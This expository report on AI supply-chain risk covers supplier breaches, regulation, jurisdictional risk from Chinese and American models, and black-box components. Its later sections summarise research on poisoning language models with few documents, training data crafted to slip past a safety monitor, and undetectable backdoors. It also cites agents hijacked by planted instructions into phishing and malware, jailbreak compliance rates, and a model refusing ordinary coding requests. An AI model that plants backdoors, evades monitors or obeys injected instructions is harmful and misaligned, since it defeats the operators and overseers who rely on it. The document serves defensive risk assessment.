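Mercor (2026) published its findings in June, after an investigation with outside specialists including Google's Mandiant. It said that the incident affected sensitive information for a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the effect on customers' information was also very limited. Many other claims are unproven. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets and secret projects had leaked are unconfirmed.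 SC Media reports that contractors have sued, alleging negligence and breach of privacy, among other things. Mercor denies the allegations.

Reports conflict on how Mercor's customers responded to the breach. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship. Yet Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Both can be true only if Meta resumed working with Mercor or Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

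For an AI lab, Mercor is a third party, LiteLLM a fourth and Trivy a fifth. Thiergart and colleagues ask for checks to this depth, and for contracts that oblige suppliers to impose the same security requirements on their subcontractors. The draft recommends something similar. But these clauses only reach suppliers that have a contract, and companies commonly install open-source tools like LiteLLM and Trivy without negotiating one. Even an excellent clause in a lab's agreement with Mercor would probably not have bound the developers of either tool.

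Suppliers this far removed are hard to keep track of, even after a breach. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to the affected experts, calls LiteLLM's product a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy rather than LiteLLM, though this may just be careless drafting.

Two narrower questions to Mercor would have been more useful than the clause. The first is whether its systems install new package versions automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe from the March attack because the image pinned its dependencies. The second is how much of the customer's material Mercor holds. Mercor says the effect on customers was limited because many of them have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. This arrangement reduced those customers' exposure without requiring them to predict which of Mercor's suppliers would fail.

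### A hosted-model supplier, from questions to a decision

Suppose the retailer's assistant, now in Tier 2 because it can approve purchases on credit, still passes about one conversation in eight to the larger hosted model. The model company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers its API but not its training systems. Its last breach was in 2025, and it took nine days to inform customers. The rest of the assessment might look like this, again with invented entries:

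| | What the supplier offers | What the retailer found or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | "Latest" can change at any time; dated versions stay fixed, with 90 days' notice before withdrawal | Move to a dated version and run 400 fixed test questions every night |
| Subprocessors | Two cloud hosts and a firm that reviews flagged conversations; 30 days' notice of additions | The reviewing firm was missing from the register; remove names and account numbers before sending anything |
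| Incident contacts | A shared mailbox; notice of a breach within 72 hours | A test message took four days to get an answer; ask for a named contact and a phone number |
| Rollback | The previous dated version, until its withdrawal | A trial switch took 20 minutes |
| Exit plan | Deletion of data on request; no help with moving | Another company's model scored 91% on the release test, below the required 95% |

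The most useful finding is that the exit plan doesn't work yet. If the supplier failed tomorrow, the retailer could not simply switch to the other company's model, because that model falls short of the retailer's release standard. It could send the conversations to staff instead. At 2,000 conversations a day, staff would have 250 extra to answer, and the support team reckons it can manage 300 for two weeks. That is a tight deadline for getting another model up to standard, so the retailer should start improving the alternative now.

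The retailer has no file to hash, so it relies on the nightly questions to detect changes to a dated version. The questions would catch a large change in behaviour, but probably not a backdoor.

The retailer could reasonably keep the supplier for questions about deliveries and returns, where staff can correct a bad answer within days, and send any conversation that affects a credit decision to a person instead of the hosted model. The approval depends on completing the move to a dated version and having a working incident contact within 30 days. It lapses after six months, or sooner if the supplier has an incident, changes owner or adds a subprocessor that can read conversations. A named manager signs to accept the remaining risk.

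If the supplier had offered only the "latest" version of the model, it would have been sensible to restrict its use further, to drafting answers for staff to check and send. A "medium risk" rating with no conditions attached would not have changed how the assistant runs.

### Volunteers and very large suppliers

An unpaid maintainer has no obligation to answer the operator's questions, so the operator has to assess the project from public evidence. It can check how many people can publish a release, whether anyone reviews changes, and how quickly the maintainers dealt with past vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's Scorecard tool automates many of these checks. If the results are poor, the operator has reason to do more of the work itself or choose another library.

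Public evidence can mislead, as XZ Utils showed. A single volunteer largely maintained this compression tool, which most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, earned the volunteer's trust, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 put a backdoor into two releases. An assessment in 2023 would have found a clean incident history and a second active maintainer, which would normally count in the project's favour. The four questions would still have helped a little, because asking about access would have shown that nobody knew who Jia Tan was.

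A very large supplier has the staff to answer a retailer's questions but little reason to negotiate. It will offer its standard contract, its published list of subprocessors and an audit report under a confidentiality agreement. The retailer can still choose among the supplier's settings, send less data and keep an alternative ready, all without the supplier's agreement. These steps produced most of the benefit in the worked assessment. They don't get the retailer an inspection of its own, and for that customers need a regulator's help or must act together.

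### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial institutions some of that leverage. Since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, assess each supplier before signing, and consider whether they are becoming too dependent on one company. Where a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm needs an exit strategy with a transition period. A hosted model that a bank uses continuously would normally fall under these rules. The bank stays responsible for its own compliance whatever the supplier does.

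A supplier that wants banks as customers therefore has to accept terms it could refuse a retailer. Banks are also allowed to pool their audits, so a cloud company can avoid hundreds of separate inspections. A 2024 regulation under DORA lets banks use suppliers' certificates and audit reports, but for critical or important functions they may not rely on those alone over time. Given the allegations against Delve, that rule seems sound for operators in other sectors too.

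DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can request information, inspect a company and impose daily penalties if it won't cooperate. For suppliers too large to negotiate with, this is better than relying on each customer's own efforts, though it protects the retailer only indirectly.

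US policy has moved towards letting each federal agency decide what assurance to require from suppliers. Agencies used to need a supplier's self-attestation, on a common form from CISA, before they could use certain third-party software (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement through memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, Vought (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and criticises it for neglecting insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware, and set assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the form, and may also require suppliers to provide a current software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, this should describe the environment actually running.

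The mandatory form provided little evidence because it was a short questionnaire that suppliers answered about themselves, although a false answer to the government carries legal risk. Fitting the checks to the risk also follows the principle behind tiers. But agencies lose bargaining power without a single mandatory form, which let a small agency demand from a large software company whatever the whole government demanded. Now the supplier can reply that other agencies don't ask for it, and a supplier willing to cooperate may face dozens of different questionnaires. Friedman and Leiserson's plan for AI bills of materials depends on government contracts making them compulsory, but M-26-05 lets each agency choose whether to require even ordinary software bills of materials.

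## Legal and political risk by country

Jurisdictional risk is the risk that comes from the laws or government a supplier, dataset or service is subject to. Ordinary supplier assessments cover it poorly, because even an honest supplier with excellent security may have to break its promises if its government orders it to. The draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards therefore requires a separate account of this risk, starting at Tier 2.

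### What the operator has to write down

The draft divides legal and political risk into four parts. The first is limits on where data may come from and where it may go. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful because DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without showing that the data had EU-level protection there.

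Sanctions and export rules restrict who may deal with whom. The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it many kinds of goods and technology. The listing does not forbid downloading the weights Zhipu publishes, but an American operator could break the law by sharing controlled technical material with Zhipu during a joint project.

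Legal compulsion means a government orders a supplier to do something, such as disclose a customer's data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid order covers data an American provider controls, even on servers abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work.

A supplier can also cut off access to an AI model for political reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned by businesses from China or other countries it does not supply, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude without any change in Singapore's laws.

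Obligations in different countries may conflict. For example, an American order for a European customer's data can leave a provider unable to obey both American and European law. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls the AI rules emerging in the EU, the US and China "fundamentally incompatible", which seems too strong for most products.

The draft requires an operator only to document these risks, so a memo that said "the supplier may have to disclose data to its government" about every supplier would arguably comply. A useful memo names the law, the route by which it could affect the system, and the operator's response. Suppose the retailer is German. Alder, which published its base model, is Chinese, and the company behind the larger hosted model is American. The memo for the retailer's Tier 2 assistant might contain these invented entries:

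| | Alder's base model, on servers in Frankfurt rented from an American cloud company | Larger hosted model, run by its American developer in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin and transfer | Conversations stay in Frankfurt; origin of Alder's training data undisclosed | Support engineers in the US can read flagged conversations, under the EU's standard contract clauses |
| Sanctions and export rules | Alder on no EU or US list on 1 December; check monthly | Terms exclude Chinese-owned customers; check again if the retailer changes owner |
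| Legal compulsion | Alder cannot reach the running copy; the cloud company could receive a US order for stored data | Developer could receive a US order for stored conversations; cut storage from 30 days to none |
| Loss of supply | Present version keeps working; later versions may not be available | Access could end at once; staff can cover for two weeks |

The base model is Chinese, but only the US government could readily order the cloud company to hand over the model's conversations. This risk would not have appeared in a memo that recorded only the developer's nationality.

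### Four questions behind "a Chinese model"

Labels such as "Chinese model" and "American cloud" run together where the developer is based, where the model runs, who can update it, and how it behaves. The answers can differ even for a single set of weights:

| | Weights on the operator's servers | Same weights, served by an American company | Developer's own API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is based | China | China | China |
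| Where the model runs | Wherever the operator chooses | Usually the US | Wherever the developer chooses, possibly China |
| Who can update it | The operator | The American company | The developer |
| How it behaves | As its training left it | The same, plus the host's filters and settings | The same, plus the developer's filters and settings |

Suppose the retailer considers a Chinese model for the 250 conversations a day that it now sends to the American one. Using the developer's API would send about 91,000 conversations a year to a company subject to Chinese law. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had this kind of use in mind in 2025 when it called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel" for gathering intelligence on Americans, as CyberScoop reported. If the retailer ran the same weights on its own servers, the developer would receive no conversations and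 could not change the model or switch it off.

This protection depends on the setup. Some models come with their own loading code, which runs on the operator's machine. If the server fetches the latest version every time it starts, the publisher can still update the model. The retailer has to pin both the weights and the code to versions it has checked, and block the server's outgoing connections.

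Moving the weights to Frankfurt doesn't remove any political slant, vulnerability to attack or hidden backdoor that the model acquired in training. The retailer also takes on the work the developer would have done, from renting chips to filtering harmful requests.

### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar (China) and Andrew Garbarino (homeland security), published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the evidence came from company documents, briefings (some classified), and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

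The chairs used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 Chinese model families for tasks that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on an undisclosed Chinese base model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer. Spending records would therefore have shown little of this use.

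Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The committee chairs also cite a September advisory in which US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale by training on those models' outputs.

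This is good evidence that Chinese models are popular and that their use is hard to trace, but the evidence that companies depend on them is more mixed. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The chairs compare the situation with that of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. A model behind a standard interface is much easier to replace than thousands of radio masts, though the comparison is fairer for a model that a company has fine-tuned and built a product around.

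The evidence that these models endanger the companies using them is weaker. The chairs accept that running the models in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The report's five headline findings don't include a Chinese developer planting a backdoor in published weights. The committees also cite a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, which shows that the army finds the model useful but not that the army can influence a copy running in the US.

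The report makes 12 recommendations. Among other things, the chairs want:

- a programme to develop American open-weight models
- a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials
- systematic testing of Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers
- a ban on them in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure.

The provenance proposals would help operators regardless of their views on China, because they would have revealed the model inside Composer 2 from the start. The proposed bans depend on who developed the model, so they would treat pinned weights on an isolated server the same as a service running in Beijing.

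The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A software vendor that sells to even one civilian agency therefore needs to know what its models were derived from. The Trump administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

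### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It published the results in September 2025 and summarised them in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI placed malicious instructions where AI agents would come across them during a task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safety training, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated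 four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The hijacking result should worry an operator whose assistant can approve purchases. But the ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates, since "12 times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. Poor safety training would explain both the hijacking and the jailbreak results, and an American model with equally poor training would be just as risky. The repeated narratives are more closely connected to Chinese law, which requires public AI services to follow the state's line on political subjects. They matter more for a news summariser than for an assistant that answers refund questions.

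In a study published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether mentioning subjects sensitive to the Chinese government made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It ran the model's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording, some of which mentioned sensitive subjects, and ran each combination five times. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request mentioned no such subject, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

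That difference is less convincing than it looks. Each wording had 250 runs, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs where one would expect about 48. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce 68 or more about once in 1,000 tries for a wording chosen in advance. With 121 wordings, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^121 ≈ 11%.

CrowdStrike also found that the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, which is much too often to be chance. It often refused after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had side effects, and did not conclude that anyone had told it to write insecure code. Whatever the cause, an operator's test questions should include the names, places and subjects that its customers will mention.

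Both studies tested models that are now old. Newer Chinese models are far more capable, which creates a different danger. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the chairs' report, it cost about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

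This danger also affects organizations that don't use the model, since attackers choose their targets. The chairs describe an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The institutions could still have been breached even if they had banned DeepSeek from all their computers.

### The case for using Chinese open-weight models

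Operators choose these models largely for their price. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Brackett (2026) writes that they perform nearly as well as leading proprietary models at a fraction of the cost. In CAISI's comparison, however, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Both can be right, because prices and models have changed since 2025 and the cost of running weights on one's own servers depends on how heavily the servers are used.

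An operator should compare the cost of finished work. Suppose a cheap model costs €0.002 per answer and gets 80% right, while a dearer one costs €0.01 and gets 90% right. If each wrong answer takes €1.50 of staff time to correct, the expected costs per conversation are

- cheap model: 0.002 + 0.20 × 1.50 = €0.302
- dearer model: 0.010 + 0.10 × 1.50 = €0.160.

The model that costs five times as much per answer costs nearly half as much overall. If the two were equally accurate, the model with the lower price per answer would cost less overall, but the retailer would save less than a cent per conversation.

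An operator that has a model's weights can also run as many tests as it likes on the exact version its customers use, and can keep that version unchanged or retrain it, though it can't read the weights like source code. A customer of a hosted model can test only the version the supplier is currently serving.

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. If Alder went bankrupt or the Chinese government banned it from dealing with foreigners, the retailer's copy would keep working. Access to later versions is less certain. The chairs report that some large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements under new licences, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. An operator could be left with a working model that becomes increasingly outdated.

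A Chinese model seems a reasonable choice for handling the retailer's ordinary questions about deliveries and returns if its weights are pinned, it runs on an isolated server, and it passes the same tests as any other model. Sending customers' names and addresses to a developer's API in China is much harder to justify.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An operator's own government can also cause it to lose a domestic supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused such a term.

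On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order also bars contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. A contractor that had embedded Claude as deeply as DoorDash embedded its hardest-to-replace model would have needed six months to replace it, which is the whole period allowed.

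The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled one of the designations unlawful. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

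The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also the legal basis for the DeepSeek order. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

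On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice the law requires. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, since it has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

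The majority's reasoning depends on who can update the model, not on where its developer is based. By that test alone, Chinese model weights running on the Pentagon's own servers would pose less risk than an American model whose developer controls the updates. Nobody would recommend that swap, so a risk assessment has to consider more than who controls updates.

For other operators, the practical risk is sudden loss of supply. A contractor that sells to both hospitals and the Pentagon can use Claude in the hospital product but not in the Pentagon one, so it needs to know which of its systems depend on Claude. A component register for each system records this.

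### Europe's dependence on American cloud companies

European governments have the same worries about American suppliers that American politicians have about Chinese ones. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. In June of that year a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval. The director said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

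Loss of service is a separate concern. After the US imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The court later decided to move to a German open-source office package.

A data centre in Frankfurt doesn't remove either risk if an American company controls it. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the customer holds the key. It helps less with AI because a model normally has to process unencrypted text. Some chips can shield data from the host computer while processing it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is probably also American.

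In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would deal with high-risk suppliers in stages. The Commission could first designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, based on factors such as whether its laws require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state before they are known to have been exploited. China has had such a rule since 2021. The Commission would then identify the key technology in 18 critical sectors and could restrict or ban the use of high-risk suppliers' components in that technology. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to remove such components after the Commission published its list of suppliers.

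The proposal does not name any country, though Huawei immediately objected that judging suppliers by their origin was discriminatory. A ban would presumably apply to an AI model only if the Commission considered it key technology in a particular sector. The retailer is unlikely to face a ban, but the vendor of the infusion pump system should plan for the possibility, because health is among the 18 sectors and replacing a component in a medical device can take years.

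The proposal's criteria include what a country's law can make a supplier do, which is better than a list of nationalities. If the Commission applied them evenly, it would also have to consider how an American order could affect a European hospital's cloud service. This would probably be much harder politically, because Europe could not replace its American providers in 36 months.

### Whether a country label is evidence

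Critics argue that country labels are used in place of evidence and serve trade policy. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry experts called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper has its own interest in the matter, but the American documents give the critics some support. The first group of recommendations in the chairs' report is headed "Build the American Alternative". The commerce secretary introduced CAISI's results by declaring that "American AI dominates". A federal judge has found that the Pentagon used a supply chain designation to punish a critic.

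CAISI's finding that R1-0528 answers 94% of malicious requests can be accurate even if the commerce secretary has a political or commercial interest in it. That interest is a reason to prefer results that others can reproduce. Because the model's weights are open, anyone with enough chips can repeat CAISI's tests. Classified findings and general warnings about Chinese influence deserve less weight in an operator's memo because the operator can't check them.

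The usual reply to the critics is that nobody can test for compulsion in advance, because a model may pass every test today and its developer may receive a secret order tomorrow. This is correct, and a good reason to consider a supplier's country even when the supplier has behaved perfectly, but it applies only to what the supplier can still read, change or withdraw. Once the retailer has pinned Alder's weights on an isolated server, a new order to Alder cannot affect that copy. An order from before the release could matter only if Alder had hidden something in the weights.

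The reply also applies to every government, but countries differ in how readily the state uses its powers, whether a supplier can fight an order in court, and whether customers would hear about it. Anthropic fought its designation publicly in two courts and won in one. A Chinese company that received a secret request from the intelligence services could probably neither challenge it in court nor disclose it, so it is reasonable to treat continuing access from China as riskier than from the US. American access still carries risk for a German hospital, and even for an American company in a dispute with its own government.

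An operator should record the mechanism that creates a risk instead of the developer's nationality, because nobody can act on an entry that says only "the developer is Chinese." A more useful entry would say that the developer can change the model without notice and that Chinese law could compel it to do so. The operator can then prevent unannounced changes by hosting the weights itself. Where a legal ban applies, the operator must obey it even if it considers the evidence for the ban weak.

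For the infusion pumps, this reasoning leads to a stricter rule than any country list. A dose should never depend on a remote service that a government, foreign or domestic, could order shut down, so the pumps need a safe way to keep working without it.

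## Black-box components and when to refuse them

Custody records, supplier assessments and memos on jurisdictional risk depend on what suppliers are willing to disclose, and some disclose almost nothing. The draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards restricts black-box components at Tier 2 and nearly always rules them out at Tier 3. Whether these restrictions are reasonable depends on what counts as a black box.

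### Three kinds of opacity

Suppose a company offers the infusion pump vendor a model that recommends doses. The company won't say which base model it used or who can change the weights, has no independent audit report, and won't let an auditor in. The vendor can't judge the risk without this information, which the company could provide.

The vendor of a closed model may keep the weights secret and still provide evidence under contract. The vendor of the retailer's larger hosted model supplies an audit report on its API, a list of subprocessors and notice before it withdraws a version. The retailer can't inspect the model but knows enough to decide which conversations to send to it.

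Large neural networks are also opaque to their own developers. Even with all the weights and training data, nobody can fully explain why a network gives a particular answer. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a tool that puts a model's internal states into words. According to the digest, the tool is good enough to suggest leads to an auditor, but its output includes made-up specific details.

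The draft restricts "black box vendors", which it defines as suppliers that refuse the minimum provenance, assurance or audit rights needed to evaluate risk. A closed service can pass, because the draft accepts independent assurance in place of audit rights and doesn't require anyone to interpret the network. Operators should treat a supplier that can't provide this evidence, such as a reseller that doesn't know which model it is serving, the same as one that refuses, because both leave the operator without the information needed to evaluate risk.

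Open-weight models with secret training data are the borderline case, and they are the norm. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The retailer's own base model, Alder-8B, is also an open-weight model with secret training data. Nearly every publisher of open weights is a black-box vendor if withholding any one item is enough, since they don't offer strangers an audit, but almost none are if a supplier has to withhold everything.

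It seems better to ask whether the operator has enough information and access to judge the risk of its own use. With Alder's weights, the retailer can pin the version, test it without limit and cut it off from the network, but it can't find out whether somebody planted hidden behavior before release. That level of access is probably enough for a model that answers refund questions but isn't enough for one whose output sets a dose, so the same weights can be acceptable in one system and a black box in another.

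### The rule at each tier

At Tier 1, the draft forbids operators to treat a supplier as trusted without minimum assurance, but lets them decide what to do if they can't get it. At Tier 2, an operator that can't get the assurance must put compensating controls in place and record the remaining risk. If that risk is high and the operator can't reduce it, the operator must refuse the component. At Tier 3, an operator that can't get the assurance must refuse the component unless it has an exceptional justification, and even then it needs compensating controls.

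The record of remaining risk should state the most harm expected and name the person who accepts the risk. For the retailer's Tier 2 assistant, which approves purchases on credit, it might read: "A hidden backdoor in Alder-8B could approve purchases we should refuse. Approvals stop at €5,000 a day and staff reconcile accounts weekly, so the loss should stay below €35,000. The finance director accepts this until 1 June."

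A Tier 3 operator could read the draft as allowing any black-box component as long as compensating controls are in place, because one of the binding requirements offers a choice between those controls and not deploying. A stricter standard appears only in a later section of "considerations", which calls black-box components "typically unacceptable without exceptional justification and compensating controls". That standard should prevail, because otherwise the word "exceptional" has no effect.

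The draft doesn't define an exceptional justification either. A sensible test is whether someone outside the project thinks refusing the component would do more harm than using it. Suppose forty hospitals already use pumps with a chip that turns out to come from a maker that won't answer questions. Removing the pumps at once would leave patients untreated, which could justify keeping them for eight months while the vendor replaces the chip. A lower price or a better benchmark score would not be a justification.

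### The case for refusal

The argument for refusing a black-box component is that somebody can plant harmful behaviour in it, testing may miss that behaviour, and without provenance to narrow the possibilities, the remaining risk is too great at Tier 3.

Planting a backdoor takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models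 much harder to poison.

The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A real attacker would want something subtler, and leading models are far larger and go through much more training afterwards. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data.

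Developers screen training data for this reason, and two recent experiments show how screening can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to write fine-tuning examples that would get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses and still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts. The setup deliberately favoured the attacker, since outside attackers rarely get to practise against the real monitor, and Anthropic has other defences behind it.

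Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data that is nearly harmless alone can be harmful in a mixture. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers, which a copy of the model had written under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the model never answered in German after this training. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German in 72% of its replies to prompts that mentioned a certain name, and never in its replies to the other test prompts. In a more worrying version, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

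Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between examples with and without the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data leads the model to connect the odd behaviour with it, but adding clean examples without the trigger supplies that contrast. The retailer could therefore train a trial model on its contractor's conversations alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when it trains on those conversations mixed with its own. It has to test the model trained on the final mixture. A customer that doesn't know what else went into a model has little reason to be reassured by a clean report on one of its datasets.

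### How much testing can find

Auditors can catch models that misbehave openly. In January 2026, an audit by Anthropic identified three models trained to commit sabotage and cleared two harmless ones, but the sabotage was barely concealed. A backdoored model can be harder to catch because it behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding their answers back to them as new prompts. This revealed the trigger in 23 of 1,067 attempts, or 2.2%, against 0.8% for repeating the same prompt. At a rate of 2.2% per attempt, 200 attempts would find the trigger with probability 1 − 0.978²⁰⁰, or about 99%. But the rate varied by model, and for Google's Gemma-3, neither method found anything in 200 attempts, the same result a tester would get from a clean model.

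Tests that use the weights do better. A prepared attacker could stop Khilar's comparison method from revealing the trigger phrase, but the method was much harder to evade when it only had to detect whether a backdoor existed. It flagged every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, but after a correction for differences in training settings it flagged none. With only six clean models, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. Older methods are weaker. Bulut cites one that scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and that needed known backdoored models for comparison. *BackFlush* (2026) adds that many detectors assume a narrow, explicit trigger and don't generalise to subtler attacks such as misinformation.

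Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. One theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the bank can only query. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and a clean version differ. Another theorem holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of model, neither close to a modern language model. Both results assume that the trainer is malicious and that certain standard problems in cryptography are too hard for any computer to solve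 in a reasonable time.

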